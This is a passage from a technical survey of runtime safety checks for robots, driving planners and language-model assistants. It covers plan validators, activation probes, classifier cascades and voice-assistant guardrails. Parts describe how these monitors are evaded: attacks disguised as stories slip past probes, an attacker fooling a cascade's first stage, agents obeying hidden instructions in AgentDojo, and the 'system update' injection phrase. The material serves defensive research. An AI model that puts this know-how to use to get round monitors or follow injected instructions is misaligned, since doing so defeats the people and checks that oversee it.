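On test data, the validator let through 2% of invalid chunks and rejected 4.9% of valid ones. If 5% of chunks are invalid, then out of 1,000 chunks it would reject 49 of the 50 invalid ones and about 47 of the 950 valid ones, so nearly half of its rejections would be false alarms. False alarms matter less here than they would for an emergency stop, because the robot only has to generate another chunk.

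The extra time is a larger problem. The check takes 183.9 ms per chunk, and with repeated attempts the average decision time grows from 614 to 1,098 ms. At 20 commands a second, a chunk of five commands lasts only 250 ms, so a real arm would stand still most of the time. The robot model is too slow for that rate even without the check. Sun and colleagues still consider the method fast enough for most of the tasks.

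Task success is also an imperfect measure of safety, because an arm can knock over a glass and still complete its task. Pre-VLA learned from penalties for collisions and drops, but its main results measure task completion and don't include how many collisions the validator prevented.

### A validator for driving plans

*DriveVer* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) checks a car's planned path for the next few seconds and is designed to run after any learned planner. It is a small network with 34 million parameters and takes 80 ms per path on an RTX 4090 desktop graphics card. That would just fit within the 90 ms left in the earlier example of a car 80 m behind another, if the check never took longer than 80 ms and the car had such a card available.

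One branch of the network estimates whether the path needs correction. If this estimate exceeds 0.75, a second branch gives a direction in which to shift the path, and DriveVer adds half of that direction to the original:

new path = old path + 0.5 × direction

The direction in which DriveVer shifts the path has a total length of 1 over all points, so no point moves by more than half a metre. A shift of that size can be enough to give a parked car more room, but it can't turn a plan to keep driving into an emergency stop. DriveVer also cannot reject a path outright.

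He and colleagues trained DriveVer on 14,000 recorded scenes, with 16 paths of varying quality for each. They used the human driver's path as the target. They tested DriveVer on four planners with NAVSIM, a benchmark of real driving scenes that scores paths out of 100. The table gives the change after adding DriveVer.

| Planner | Overall score | Progress along the route | Time to collision | No at-fault collision |
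|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | +0.9 | +1.9 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| AdaThinkDrive | +0.6 | +2.9 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| ELF-VLA | +0.5 | +1.9 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| DrivoR | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

DriveVer raised every overall score, but mostly because the cars made more progress. Scores for time to collision fell for all four planners, and the collision score improved for only one. The overall score gives progress and time to collision equal weight, so a large gain in progress can outweigh a small loss in time to collision. On a newer version of the benchmark, the time-to-collision scores hardly changed. DriveVer improves average driving, but these results don't show that it prevents crashes.

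When He and colleagues corrected every path without first estimating whether it needed correction, the score of DrivoR, the strongest planner, fell from 93.7 to 93.5. Once a planner is good enough, a validator's errors lower the score more than its corrections raise it.

### How long a verdict stays valid

Checking a whole chunk at once spreads the checking time over many commands. Pre-VLA's check takes 184 ms for five commands, or about 37 ms each. If checking 50 commands took no longer, the time would be less than 4 ms each.

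The check is only as reliable as the prediction it uses, and a person can walk 1.6 m during a one-second chunk of fifty commands. To guarantee safety for all fifty, the check has to reject any chunk whose last movements pass within 1.6 m of where someone is now, even if that person is standing still. Longer chunks therefore lead to either more false alarms or a weaker guarantee.

A designer can avoid part of this conflict by storing the assumptions along with the verdict. The slow validator might approve a chunk on the condition that nobody comes within a metre and the cup stays where it is. A fast check compares these conditions with the sensor readings in every control cycle and cancels the rest of the chunk if one fails.

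Cars that use learned planners typically replace each plan long before it ends. A model that plans 6.4 seconds ahead ten times a second uses only the first tenth of a second of each plan. The rest is there to show that this first part leads somewhere safe. The validator must therefore check ten plans a second, even though each one covers 6.4 seconds. The long plan does help when a check finishes late, because the car can keep following the last approved plan. At 50 km/h, a 300 ms delay means the car drives about 4 m on the older plan, which doesn't account for anything that has entered the road since it was made.

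### Comparing a car's stated reasoning with its path

Some driving models generate a text description of a planned maneuver before they generate a trajectory. Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from NVIDIA with 10 billion parameters, might output "change lane to the left because of slower traffic ahead" and then a 6.4-second trajectory. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tested whether a monitor could catch dangerous plans by comparing the description with the trajectory.

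Researchers collected 150 pairs of reasoning and trajectory from a simulator and judged them by hand. In 50 pairs the reasoning was unreliable, usually because it described something that wasn't there, such as a car ahead that was actually in the next lane. Reasoning about lane changes was reliable in only 16 of 42 cases. In 26 of the 100 pairs with reliable reasoning, the trajectory didn't match the reasoning.

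Seven of the 26 mismatched trajectories were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. A monitor that flagged every mismatch would therefore catch 7 of the 9 unsafe trajectories. With so few unsafe trajectories, its true catch rate in similar cases could be anywhere from about 40% to 97%.

The automatic monitor gives the text and the trajectory to a language model, which scores how well they agree. When the model had only raw coordinates, it made mistakes on bends, where a car that stays in its lane seems to swerve. Yu and colleagues therefore added the car's distance from the centre of its lane at each point, taken from a detailed map. Claude Opus 5.5 performed best of the four language models. With it, false reports of a mismatch fell from 15 to 4 among the 74 matching pairs, and the monitor found 21 of the 26 real mismatches.

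The improved monitor is much weaker as a safety alarm. It flagged all seven unsafe mismatches, but it also flagged 18 to 38 of the 91 safe trajectories, depending on the language model. At ten plans a second, even the lowest rate would produce about two false alarms a second. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so ordinary driving might produce fewer. In a separate set of 15 unsafe trajectories from hazardous scenes, the monitor flagged between 7 and 10.

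To be useful on the road, the monitor would also need an automatic way to filter out unreliable reasoning, which people did by hand before the main test. It would have to deliver each verdict within 100 ms to keep up with the car's plans. Yu and colleagues have no delay figure for the most accurate version because they ran it through a service that doesn't report the time per query.

For now, the comparison looks more useful for finding dangerous scenes in recorded drives, where false alarms only waste a reviewer's time. If it ran in a car, a mismatch could prompt a closer check of the plan without triggering the brakes.

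### The dispute over driving architecture

Car developers disagree about how much structure to put around a learned driver. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* calls an independent onboard validation layer "non-negotiable" for expanding a driverless service. The layer compares every proposed trajectory with physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo describes the layer as AI-based, so it doesn't rely on fixed rules alone.

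The same post finds that vision-language models reason well about unusual scenes but are "too slow for real-time control" and have too little spatial awareness. Waymo therefore uses a fast network that combines camera, lidar and radar data for immediate reactions, and a vision-language model for slower judgements, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. If a vehicle is burning ahead and the lane beside it is free, the fast network may find nothing in the way, while the slower model can suggest another route. Waymo's largest models are too big to run in the car, so it also trains smaller ones to imitate them.

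NVIDIA offers other companies a similar combination. Its Halos software puts rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking and collision warning, alongside end-to-end models such as Alpamayo. Fixed rules are easier to analyse in advance than a learned validator, and their running time is easier to bound, but they cover fewer situations. For example, emergency braking can respond to an obstacle but not to a police officer's hand signals.

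Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driking* names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies that go further towards end-to-end driving, in which one network turns sensor data directly into steering commands. These companies claim their systems can reason like humans. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the technical argument for this approach in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. In a system of separate modules, engineers tune perception to detect objects well, which is only loosely related to driving well. Each module also passes on a simplified and slightly delayed summary of the scene, so the planner never receives details the summary leaves out, such as a pedestrian's glance over the shoulder. Training everything together for the final driving task avoids those losses.

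This argument supports using a learned planner but leaves open whether a separate check should follow the planner. Guan and colleagues note that "end-to-end" has taken on too many meanings, and that many systems called end-to-end keep safety filters or internal maps of the scene. You therefore can't tell from the label whether a company's cars use a runtime check.

A stronger argument against a validation layer is that it can cause harm. Suppose a planner produces one crash-causing plan in 100,000 and the validator catches 80% of them. The validator also rejects one safe plan in 1,000, and one in 1,000 of these false rejections makes the car brake so suddenly that another car hits it. Per million plans, the validator prevents 8 crashes and causes 1. If the planner improves to produce a tenth as many crash-causing plans and the validator stays the same, the validator prevents 0.8 crashes and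 still causes 1. DriveVer's effect when it corrected every path from the strongest planner is a small real example of this.

Defenders of Waymo's approach can reply that the validator can improve too, and that a learned planner's rarest failures are the hardest to find in testing. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that even the best models still hallucinate, and that a physical system can't undo an error the way a user can refresh a page. He also said Waymo had found that pure end-to-end systems couldn't meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. Axios adds that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with Waymo's long head start.

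Waymo reports more than a tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, over more than 100 million miles. This public evidence supports the safety of Waymo's system as a whole, but it can't show how much the validation layer contributed, because the cars also have lidar, radar, detailed maps and a limited operating area. Comparing Waymo's crash rate with Tesla's wouldn't isolate the validation layer's effect either, since Tesla relies on cameras alone.

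Neither of Waymo's posts gives the layer's delay, how often it rejects a trajectory or how many dangerous ones it misses. Waymo could measure how much the layer helps by replaying the rejected trajectories in simulation and counting how many would have ended in a crash and how often the replacement was worse. Outside researchers can't do this for Waymo's cars, but they could test an open model such as Alpamayo with and without a validator in the same simulated scenes, using traffic that reacts to the car. Guan and colleagues warn that scores for how closely a planned path matches a recorded one are limited evidence of safe driving.

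### When the planner and the validator make the same mistake

A validator adds the most safety when it fails in different situations from the planner. Suppose the planner makes a dangerous plan once in 10,000 scenes and the validator misses 1% of dangerous plans. If their errors are independent, a dangerous plan gets through once in a million scenes. But if both use the same perception software, and 90% of the dangerous plans arise because that software failed to detect a person, the validator can catch only the other 10%, since the person is missing from its input too. A dangerous plan then gets through about once in 11,000 scenes, which is hardly better than having no validator.

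All the learned validators in this section share learned perception with the systems they check or might check. DriveVer takes its image encoder from DrivoR, one of its four test planners. That may help explain why DrivoR gained least, although it also had the least room to improve. Sun and colleagues describe Pre-VLA's core design idea as reusing what a robot model has already learned to perceive. The language-conditioned filter uses π0.5's encoder, so if π0.5 controlled the robot, both could misread the same image. Tabbara and colleagues tested the filter with a scripted controller that had the objects' exact positions, so their results don't reveal this problem.

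Speed is one reason for a safety check to share the planner's image encoding. The language-conditioned filter spent 42 of its 43 ms encoding images, so sharing could reduce such a check to about 1 ms. However, the check would lose much of its independence from the planner.

The reasoning monitor has a similar weakness. If Alpamayo mistakes an occupied lane for an empty one, it may write that the lane is free and then steer into it. The monitor raises no alarm because the text and the trajectory agree. Of the 50 unreliable pieces of reasoning, 43 contained an error about the scene.

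Even in Waymo's system, the validation layer may not be fully separate from the planner it checks. According to Waymo, the decoder that generates the car's trajectories also produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the validation layer relies heavily on those signals, an error in the decoder could affect both the plan and its check. Waymo doesn't explain how much the layer relies on them.

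Simplex and control barrier functions do not protect against this either, because their proofs assume that the measured distance is correct. If the sensor places the wall 15 cm too far away, the barrier filter in the earlier example will let the robot drive into it at low speed, even though the filter's formula holds at every step.

A validator can have its own perception system, which can be simpler than the planner's. To block a collision, it only has to detect something solid in the way, and radar or lidar can do that without identifying the object. In the Tempe crash, a separate check that tracked Elaine Herzberg without classifying her would have kept the earlier positions that Uber's software discarded, and might have predicted that she would cross the car's path. It would also have reacted to more plastic bags and clouds of steam, so its alarms would have needed a milder response than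 full braking.

A designer can measure how often a validator misses the same objects as its planner by hiding objects in simulation. The designer first removes a pedestrian from the planner's input only, then from the raw data of one sensor that both systems use. If the validator stops most of the dangerous plans in the first test but few in the second, its catch rate in ordinary testing overstates how well it protects against failures of that sensor.

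## Reading a model's internal activations as a cheap check

Most of the language-conditioned filter's delay came from turning camera images and a sentence into numbers. A robot or chatbot that runs on a large model already computes similar numbers to act. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as input, so it skips the slow step.

### How a linear probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which also reflect the tokens that came before. In a vision-language-action model, some of the tokens come from the camera image. A weighted sum of the activations is often enough to tell, for instance, whether a text is about weapons, even though nobody assigns a meaning to any single activation.

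A linear probe calculates that sum:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds b. For example, if h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1.5, 0.5, −2) and b = −1, the probe's output is 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5. If the alarm threshold is 0, this input raises an alarm.

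To train the probe, engineers collect examples that people or another model have labelled harmful or harmless. They run the examples through the main model, record the activations, and adjust w and b until the harmful examples score high and the harmless ones low. The main model stays the same. They then use a separate set of harmless examples to choose a threshold that keeps false alarms within a limit.

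### What a probe costs

Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters has 8,192 activations per token in each layer. A probe on one layer needs 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 16,000 operations per token. The model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, or 140 billion. The probe therefore increases the computation by about one part in 8.5 million.

Reading every layer still takes little compute. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion.

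Operation counts leave out the time it takes to copy the activations. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, measured this on a model with 7 billion parameters. Copying one layer caused no measurable delay when the model handled one request at a time, and slowed it by 0.067% when it handled eight. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, report that a complete probe on the robot model π0.5 takes 0.026 ms. That is negligible compared with the 20 ms between the robot arm's commands or the 90 ms the car has for a check. It is 26 times the time available in the trading example, but no large model could run in that time.

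A probe also can't give a reading until the model has processed the input up to the probe's layer, and it can't give a new one until the model runs again. If a robot runs its model only once per action chunk, the probe can't detect someone who reaches in partway through the chunk, so the robot still needs the fast sensor check that can interrupt it.

### How the scores are combined

A probe scores each token, and the designer has to choose a rule for combining these scores into a single decision. The rule largely determines how early the alarm comes. Suppose an assistant generates 50 tokens a second. The first 200 tokens of its reply are harmless and each scores 0, then the reply turns harmful and every token scores 1. With an alarm threshold of 0.9, four common rules give very different delays.

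| Rule | Harmful tokens before the alarm | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score of any token | 1 | 20 ms |
| Moving average: half the new score plus half the previous average | 4 | 80 ms |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 15 | 300 ms |
| Average of the whole reply | just over 1,800 | 36 s |

Taking the highest score is fastest, but a single stray token can cause a false alarm. A moving average avoids this and requires storing only one number. With a lower threshold, an average over the whole reply would raise the alarm sooner, but the delay would still grow with the length of the harmless opening.

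Training a probe to flag a harmful reply before it is finished is difficult because the labels usually apply to whole conversations. Suppose two replies begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to explain how to make a poison. Ordinary training labels the shared paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other, which pushes the probe towards scoring that harmless paragraph at 50%.

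Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting each token during training in proportion to e^(z/τ), where z is the probe's score averaged over 16 tokens and τ is a constant. With τ = 1, a token with z = 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with z = −4. Training therefore barely penalizes the probe for rating the opening paragraph harmless, as long as its score rises once the harmful part begins. It heavily penalizes a confident alarm in a harmless reply, which suits a system where one alarm blocks the rest of the reply. In tests on recorded attacks, averaging and weighting each reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both reduced it most.

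### Detecting high-stakes conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations, such as those about medical or investment advice, in which the model's answer could lead to serious harm. The probes read activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training examples. The test examples came from six existing collections, which included medical notes, conversations about mental health and attempts to provoke harmful answers.

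The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, about as good as separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and used about a millionth of the computation. But with a threshold that allowed a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language model caught 55%. Neither is accurate enough to be used alone to block conversations, though a probe with a looser threshold could select which ones to check more closely.

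GPT-4o also labelled the test examples, so the probes may partly have learned to predict what GPT-4o would label "high-stakes". McKenzie and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that people mostly agreed with the labels.

In these tests, a simple average over all tokens did almost as well as the best rule. That makes sense if the signs of a high-stakes conversation are spread throughout the text. But an attacker can hide one harmful request in a very long prompt.

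### Inputs unlike the training data

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on other kinds of input, including requests hidden in entire codebases. The harmless prompts in the long-prompt test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

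| Check | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Attacks disguised as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, best ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
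| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a separate classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

Averaging over all tokens missed nearly every long attack, because a few harmful sentences hardly change the average of several hundred thousand tokens. The moving average found the attacks but also flagged 13.6% of the harmless prompts, because the score has more chances to spike in a longer prompt.

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. In a very long prompt, many tokens with small weights can together outweigh a few with large weights. Kramár and colleagues therefore calculated the weighted average separately for every run of ten tokens and used the highest result. This reduced the share of attacks missed from 88% to 3% without training on long prompts. Training on long prompts gave similar results but cost 22 times as much.

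The new rule hardly helped with the disguised attacks, which the researchers created by having Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each request as part of a story. The ten-token probe missed 42% of these, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it also missed more of the attacks that built up over several turns than Flash did. This is partly because the researchers set the threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. They also acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. Google has nevertheless used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini products.

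### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic screens conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first system used separate language models as classifiers. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, that system increased the computation needed by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

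*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reading the main model's own activations can reduce the compute needed for safety checks. On prompts about biological weapons, a probe with a moving average performed better than a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the main model, but worse than one that used 9%. A retrained copy of the main model's last layer did about as well as a classifier that used 25%, while using an estimated 4% or so itself. These compute figures are only illustrative, because the true ones depend on confidential details of the models. The recorded attacks also came from people trying to defeat other classifiers, so the results don't show how well the probes would withstand attacks aimed at them.

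The 2026 system did face direct attacks. A probe reads all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it generates a reply. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, examines the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Their scores on attacks agreed less than those of two separate classifiers.

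In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges the probe passed on were flagged. The system used about a fortieth of the computing needed to run a single classifier on every exchange. Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the computing needed to run the model.

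Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts to defeat the system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness, and no method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. In the previous generation, 13 serious weaknesses were found in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, we would expect three or four in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could be partly luck. There is much stronger evidence that the new system saves computing than that it is more secure.

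### Cascades and their slow cases

Anthropic's system is a cascade, in which a cheap check examines every case and a costlier one examines only the cases it flags. Suppose a probe takes 0.1 ms and sends 2% of cases to a classifier that takes 200 ms. The average delay is

0.1 + 0.02 × 200 = 4.1 ms

A cascade lowers the average delay but doesn't remove the slow cases. Out of 1,000 cases, 980 take 0.1 ms and 20 take 200.1 ms, so if the action has to wait for the classifier, the 99th percentile is still about 200 ms.

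Sending only 0.5% of cases to the classifier would reduce the average to 1.1 ms and the 99th percentile to 0.1 ms. But a machine that makes ten decisions a second would still have to wait 200 ms about 180 times an hour. A car with 90 ms to spare would miss its deadline each time. If the deadline is hard, the designer has to judge the cascade by its slowest stage.

The slow cases may also come at the worst moments. A probe sends unusual-looking inputs to the slower classifier, and a child running into the road looks more unusual than an empty lane. On a shared server, bursts of these inputs also cause queueing. At 1,000 requests a second, sending 2% to the classifier keeps four copies of it busy on average. If a burst of suspicious requests raises the share to 10%, the server needs 20 copies, and with fewer, delays grow well beyond 200 ms.

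A cascade also can't catch anything that the probe misses. If the probe flags 95% of harmful cases and the classifier confirms 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. Cunningham and colleagues (2025) warned that an attacker who can fool the weak first stage never reaches the strong one. The usual remedy is to lower the probe's threshold so that it flags more cases, but more cases are then slowed by the classifier.

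A system can limit the slow cases by letting the probe both accept and reject the clear ones. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower one, rejects those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. This cascade sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. McKenzie and colleagues sent the language model the cases whose probe scores were closest to the middle of the range. The probe combined with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that examined only 40% of cases did as well as the same Llama model examining all of them.

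Neither method speeds up the second stage. If a late verdict is acceptable, the designer can let the system act while the classifier is still running. The other option is to use the fallback whenever the probe is unsure. This treats every uncertain case as an alarm, which makes the delay predictable but loses the accuracy of the slower classifier.

### Probes in robot models

*Progress Probes* applies the same idea to π0.5. Instead of learning what failure looks like, the probe learns to estimate how much of a task remains. For training, Bhardwaj and colleagues took recordings of successful runs and labelled each moment with the share of time left, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. Nobody had to label the recordings by hand or collect failures. At runtime, the monitor compares the probe's estimate with the time that has passed:

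alarm score = estimated share remaining − (1 − t/μ)

Here t is the time since the start, and μ is the average length of a successful run. If a task normally takes 20 seconds, half of it should remain after 10 seconds. If the probe estimates that 80% remains, the alarm score is 0.3, which would trigger an alarm at a threshold of 0.25.

The researchers tested the monitor on 600 simulated runs, half of them failures. They compared it with SAFE-LSTM, which also reads activations but is trained on failures as well as successes, and with Robometer, a separate 4-billion-parameter vision-language model that they fine-tuned for these tasks. The catch rates are for thresholds that allow a 5% false-alarm rate.

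| Monitor | Time per check | Failures caught by halfway | Failures caught by the end | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0.026 ms | 19% | 64% | 60% of the way through |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.18 ms | 37% | 72% | 53% |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 550 ms | 34% | 72% | 56% |

The probe was about 20,000 times as fast as Robometer, but its alarms came slightly later. A monitor can't raise an alarm until the robot is visibly behind, and in a task that lasts many seconds, this wait is far longer than the computation. The probe caught none of the failures in the first quarter of a run. It is therefore suited to decisions such as whether to restart the task, but it can't replace a check that prevents collisions.

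The monitor also measures only lateness, so it may miss an arm that knocks over a glass while working at the normal pace, and it may raise an alarm when an arm pauses for a person.

On a real robot arm, the results varied widely between tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran six tasks 20 times each and measured how well the score separated moments before a failure from moments after it. The AUROC was 0.92 for moving an open bag of sweets and 0.87 for stacking blocks, but 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, which is worse than guessing. They suggest that spilled beans take up too little of the image to change the activations much. That may not be the whole explanation, because probes trained only on other tasks scored 0.84 on pouring coffee beans. With only 20 runs per task, the individual figures are unreliable. They report an overall AUROC of 0.78, although the six task scores average 0.72.

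A probe can also help detect a mistake before it happens. *Adaptive Safety Probing for Resource-Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a probe that predicts which object the arm is about to grasp. If the instruction names a cup and the probe predicts a knife, the system can intervene before the gripper closes. A second monitor identifies the parts of the camera image that most influence the movement. Both monitors need little computation, and the system runs its more demanding defences only when one of them detects a wrong target, a broken rule or an uncertain movement.

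In simulation, this reduced running time by up to 40% compared with defences that were always on. As with any cascade, a designer can't work out from the total time saved how long the arm has to wait when a defence starts. The probe also relies on the robot model's perception, so it may not raise an alarm if the model mistakes the knife for the cup.

### New inputs, closed models and updates

The most serious objection to probes is that they learn shortcuts that fail on new inputs. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after they removed the word "emergency". Jokes and ethical-sounding phrases such as "responsible money laundering" lowered the probe's scores for high-stakes conversations.

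Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the probe's intended setting improved McKenzie and colleagues' results, and with more examples the probes did better than Llama-3.3-70B used as a separate classifier. But this helps only with inputs that resemble the new examples, and an attacker will look for inputs that don't. Similarly, in the Gemini results, a better way of combining scores solved the problem of long prompts but not the problem of disguised requests.

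Probes also require access to the model's activations. A company that rents a model through an online service normally receives only the output, so it has to rely on the provider's probes or pay for a separate classifier. Robot makers often do have access, because π0.5 and several similar models are open, and a machine that runs its own model can read the activations locally.

Each probe is also fitted to one version of one model. Further training can change what the activations represent, so the old probe may give meaningless scores. Fitting a new one takes little work if the developer has kept the labelled examples. Anthropic's probe for Claude Sonnet 4 needed only about a quarter of the available training data, and more did not improve it. For a progress probe, the developer can replay the recorded runs through the new model without moving a robot. Testing takes longer, because the developer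 has to choose a new threshold and measure false alarms again before the updated model goes into service. A robot that receives a new model every week may never complete the hours of safe operation needed to confirm a low false-alarm rate.

### When the false-alarm rate doesn't hold

Gao tested whether a threshold chosen on one set of cases keeps its false-alarm rate on another. One experiment used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which an attacker hides instructions in the data that an AI agent reads. Before the agent's next step, the probe predicted whether the agent would carry out the attacker's instructions. The agent attempted each task ten times, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for that task. This standard is strict because a 5% false-alarm rate per attempt would become about 40% over ten independent safe attempts.

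Gao set the threshold using 100 tasks with safe attempts, aiming for a false alarm rate of no more than 10%. Only four of these tasks scored above the threshold. On new tasks, the false alarm rate was 18.67% (14 out of 75). If the new tasks had been like the old ones, a rate this high would have occurred less than 0.2% of the time. The two sets probably differed in some way that affected the probe's scores.

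A high AUROC did not rule out such problems. Another version of the probe, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92. But with a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed the attacker. Gao had planned for 40 such tasks, but the small sample is unlikely to explain a catch rate of zero.

In another experiment, the probe had to predict when a web-browsing agent would fail at its task. Gao had only 23 independent safe cases for setting the threshold. Suppose the designer sets the threshold at the highest score among those cases. If the true false-alarm rate at that score were 10%, the chance that all 23 cases would score at or below it would be 0.9²³, or about 9%. Gao required this chance to be no more than 5%, which takes 29 cases to limit the false-alarm rate to 10% and 59 to limit it to 5%. This is the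 3/N rule applied to choosing a threshold. With only 23 cases, the system did not set a threshold and raised no alarms, which Gao reports as an abstention and not as a false-alarm rate of zero.

Six more safe cases would have been enough to set a threshold for the 10% limit. But the browser agent could still have had the same problem as the office tasks, where 100 cases were more than enough but the new tasks were different. To guard against this, an operator can first run the probe silently on real traffic, as Anthropic did for a month, and let it stop actions only if the measured rate stays within the limit.

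## Checking in parallel while the system speaks or acts

The 500 ms language-model reviewer is too slow to approve each of the robot arm's commands, but it can monitor the arm as it moves and interrupt it after flagging a problem. The drawback of checking in parallel is that the arm may cause harm before it stops.

### How much harm gets through

If harm builds up at a steady rate, its size depends on how long the system takes to notice and stop:

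harm before intervention ≈ rate of harm × (detection delay + stopping delay)

The detection delay runs from the start of the harmful behaviour to the verdict, and the stopping delay runs from the verdict to the end of the harm. Suppose the arm pours coffee beside the cup at 20 ml per second. The reviewer takes 500 ms to check an image and the arm needs 250 ms to tilt the pot back, so about 15 ml lands on the table. If the reviewer handles one image at a time and has just started on an earlier one when the spill begins, detection can take up to a second and the spill can reach 25 ml. Most people would accept that in return for an arm that moves normally.

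The formula doesn't fit harm that happens all at once, such as a bank transfer, a deleted file or a cut from a knife. If a transfer becomes final 200 ms after the program requests it, a 500 ms parallel check cannot stop the first bad transfer, only later ones. Even gradual harm can build up too fast. EU rules allow trading firms five seconds to generate a real-time alert, and at Knight Capital's rate of about 1,500 trades a second, a firm could make 7,500 trades before the alert appears. A designer should therefore work out the worst thing the system could do in the time it takes to detect a problem and stop the system, and use a blocking check if that would be unacceptable.

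For harm that builds up gradually, missed cases often matter more than slow detection. Suppose a bad episode lasts 30 seconds without intervention, and a check catches 90% of episodes and ends those after 0.75 seconds. The average episode then lasts 3.7 seconds, and the 10% it misses account for 3 of them. Halving the delay would reduce the average to 3.3 seconds, while halving the misses would reduce it to 2.2. A slower but more accurate checker can therefore be the better choice, which is rarely true of a blocking check.

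### Two ways to build a voice assistant

Speech suits parallel checking because speaking is slow. An assistant speaks perhaps 2.4 words a second, and a computer can write and read text many times faster.

Developers build voice assistants in two ways. A chained assistant uses one model to transcribe speech, a second to write a reply and a third to speak it. A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces audio directly. OpenAI's *Voice agents* recommends a speech-to-speech model for natural conversation with little delay, and a chained assistant for support calls, for processes with many approvals, and when the developer wants a lasting transcript.

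In the chained design, the whole conversation passes through text before anyone hears a reply. A check can examine the transcript before the text model answers, and the answer before the assistant speaks it. The checker and the text model use the same transcript, so any error in transcribing the caller's speech reaches both.

A speech-to-speech model hears the caller directly, while the checker reads a transcript from a separate process. According to OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents*, this transcript can arrive after the model has started to reply, and is best treated as a rough guide to what the caller said. The model might therefore understand a request that the checker passed only because the transcript was garbled.

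A developer can still put a blocking check in front of a speech-to-speech model by switching off automatic replies. The service then detects when the caller has stopped talking but waits for the developer's program to request a reply. LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* describes a ready-made program for this, which sits between the caller and OpenAI's service. The program forwards the audio unchanged, waits for the transcript, and requests a reply only if the transcript passes the check. Otherwise it has the assistant speak a warning.

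The caller hears silence while the transcriber and the checker work. If transcription takes 300 ms and the check takes 100 ms (assumed figures), the total is 400 ms, twice the 200 ms left for a check in the earlier voice example.

The LiteLLM example blocks fixed phrases, including "system update", which attackers use to insert false instructions. It would also block a caller who asks whether the latest system update broke their phone. A checker that can tell these uses apart may not be available, because only LiteLLM's own content filter supports this mode. If an operator configures another company's checker for it, the program logs an error and starts without that check, leaving callers' speech unscreened. An operator who doesn't read the log could believe the check is running, so every installation should include a test call with a forbidden phrase.

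### Running a guardrail first or alongside

OpenAI's *Guardrails* describes the runtime checks, called guardrails, in the company's software kit for building AI agents. By default, a guardrail that checks user input starts at the same time as the main model, but developers can have it finish before the model starts.

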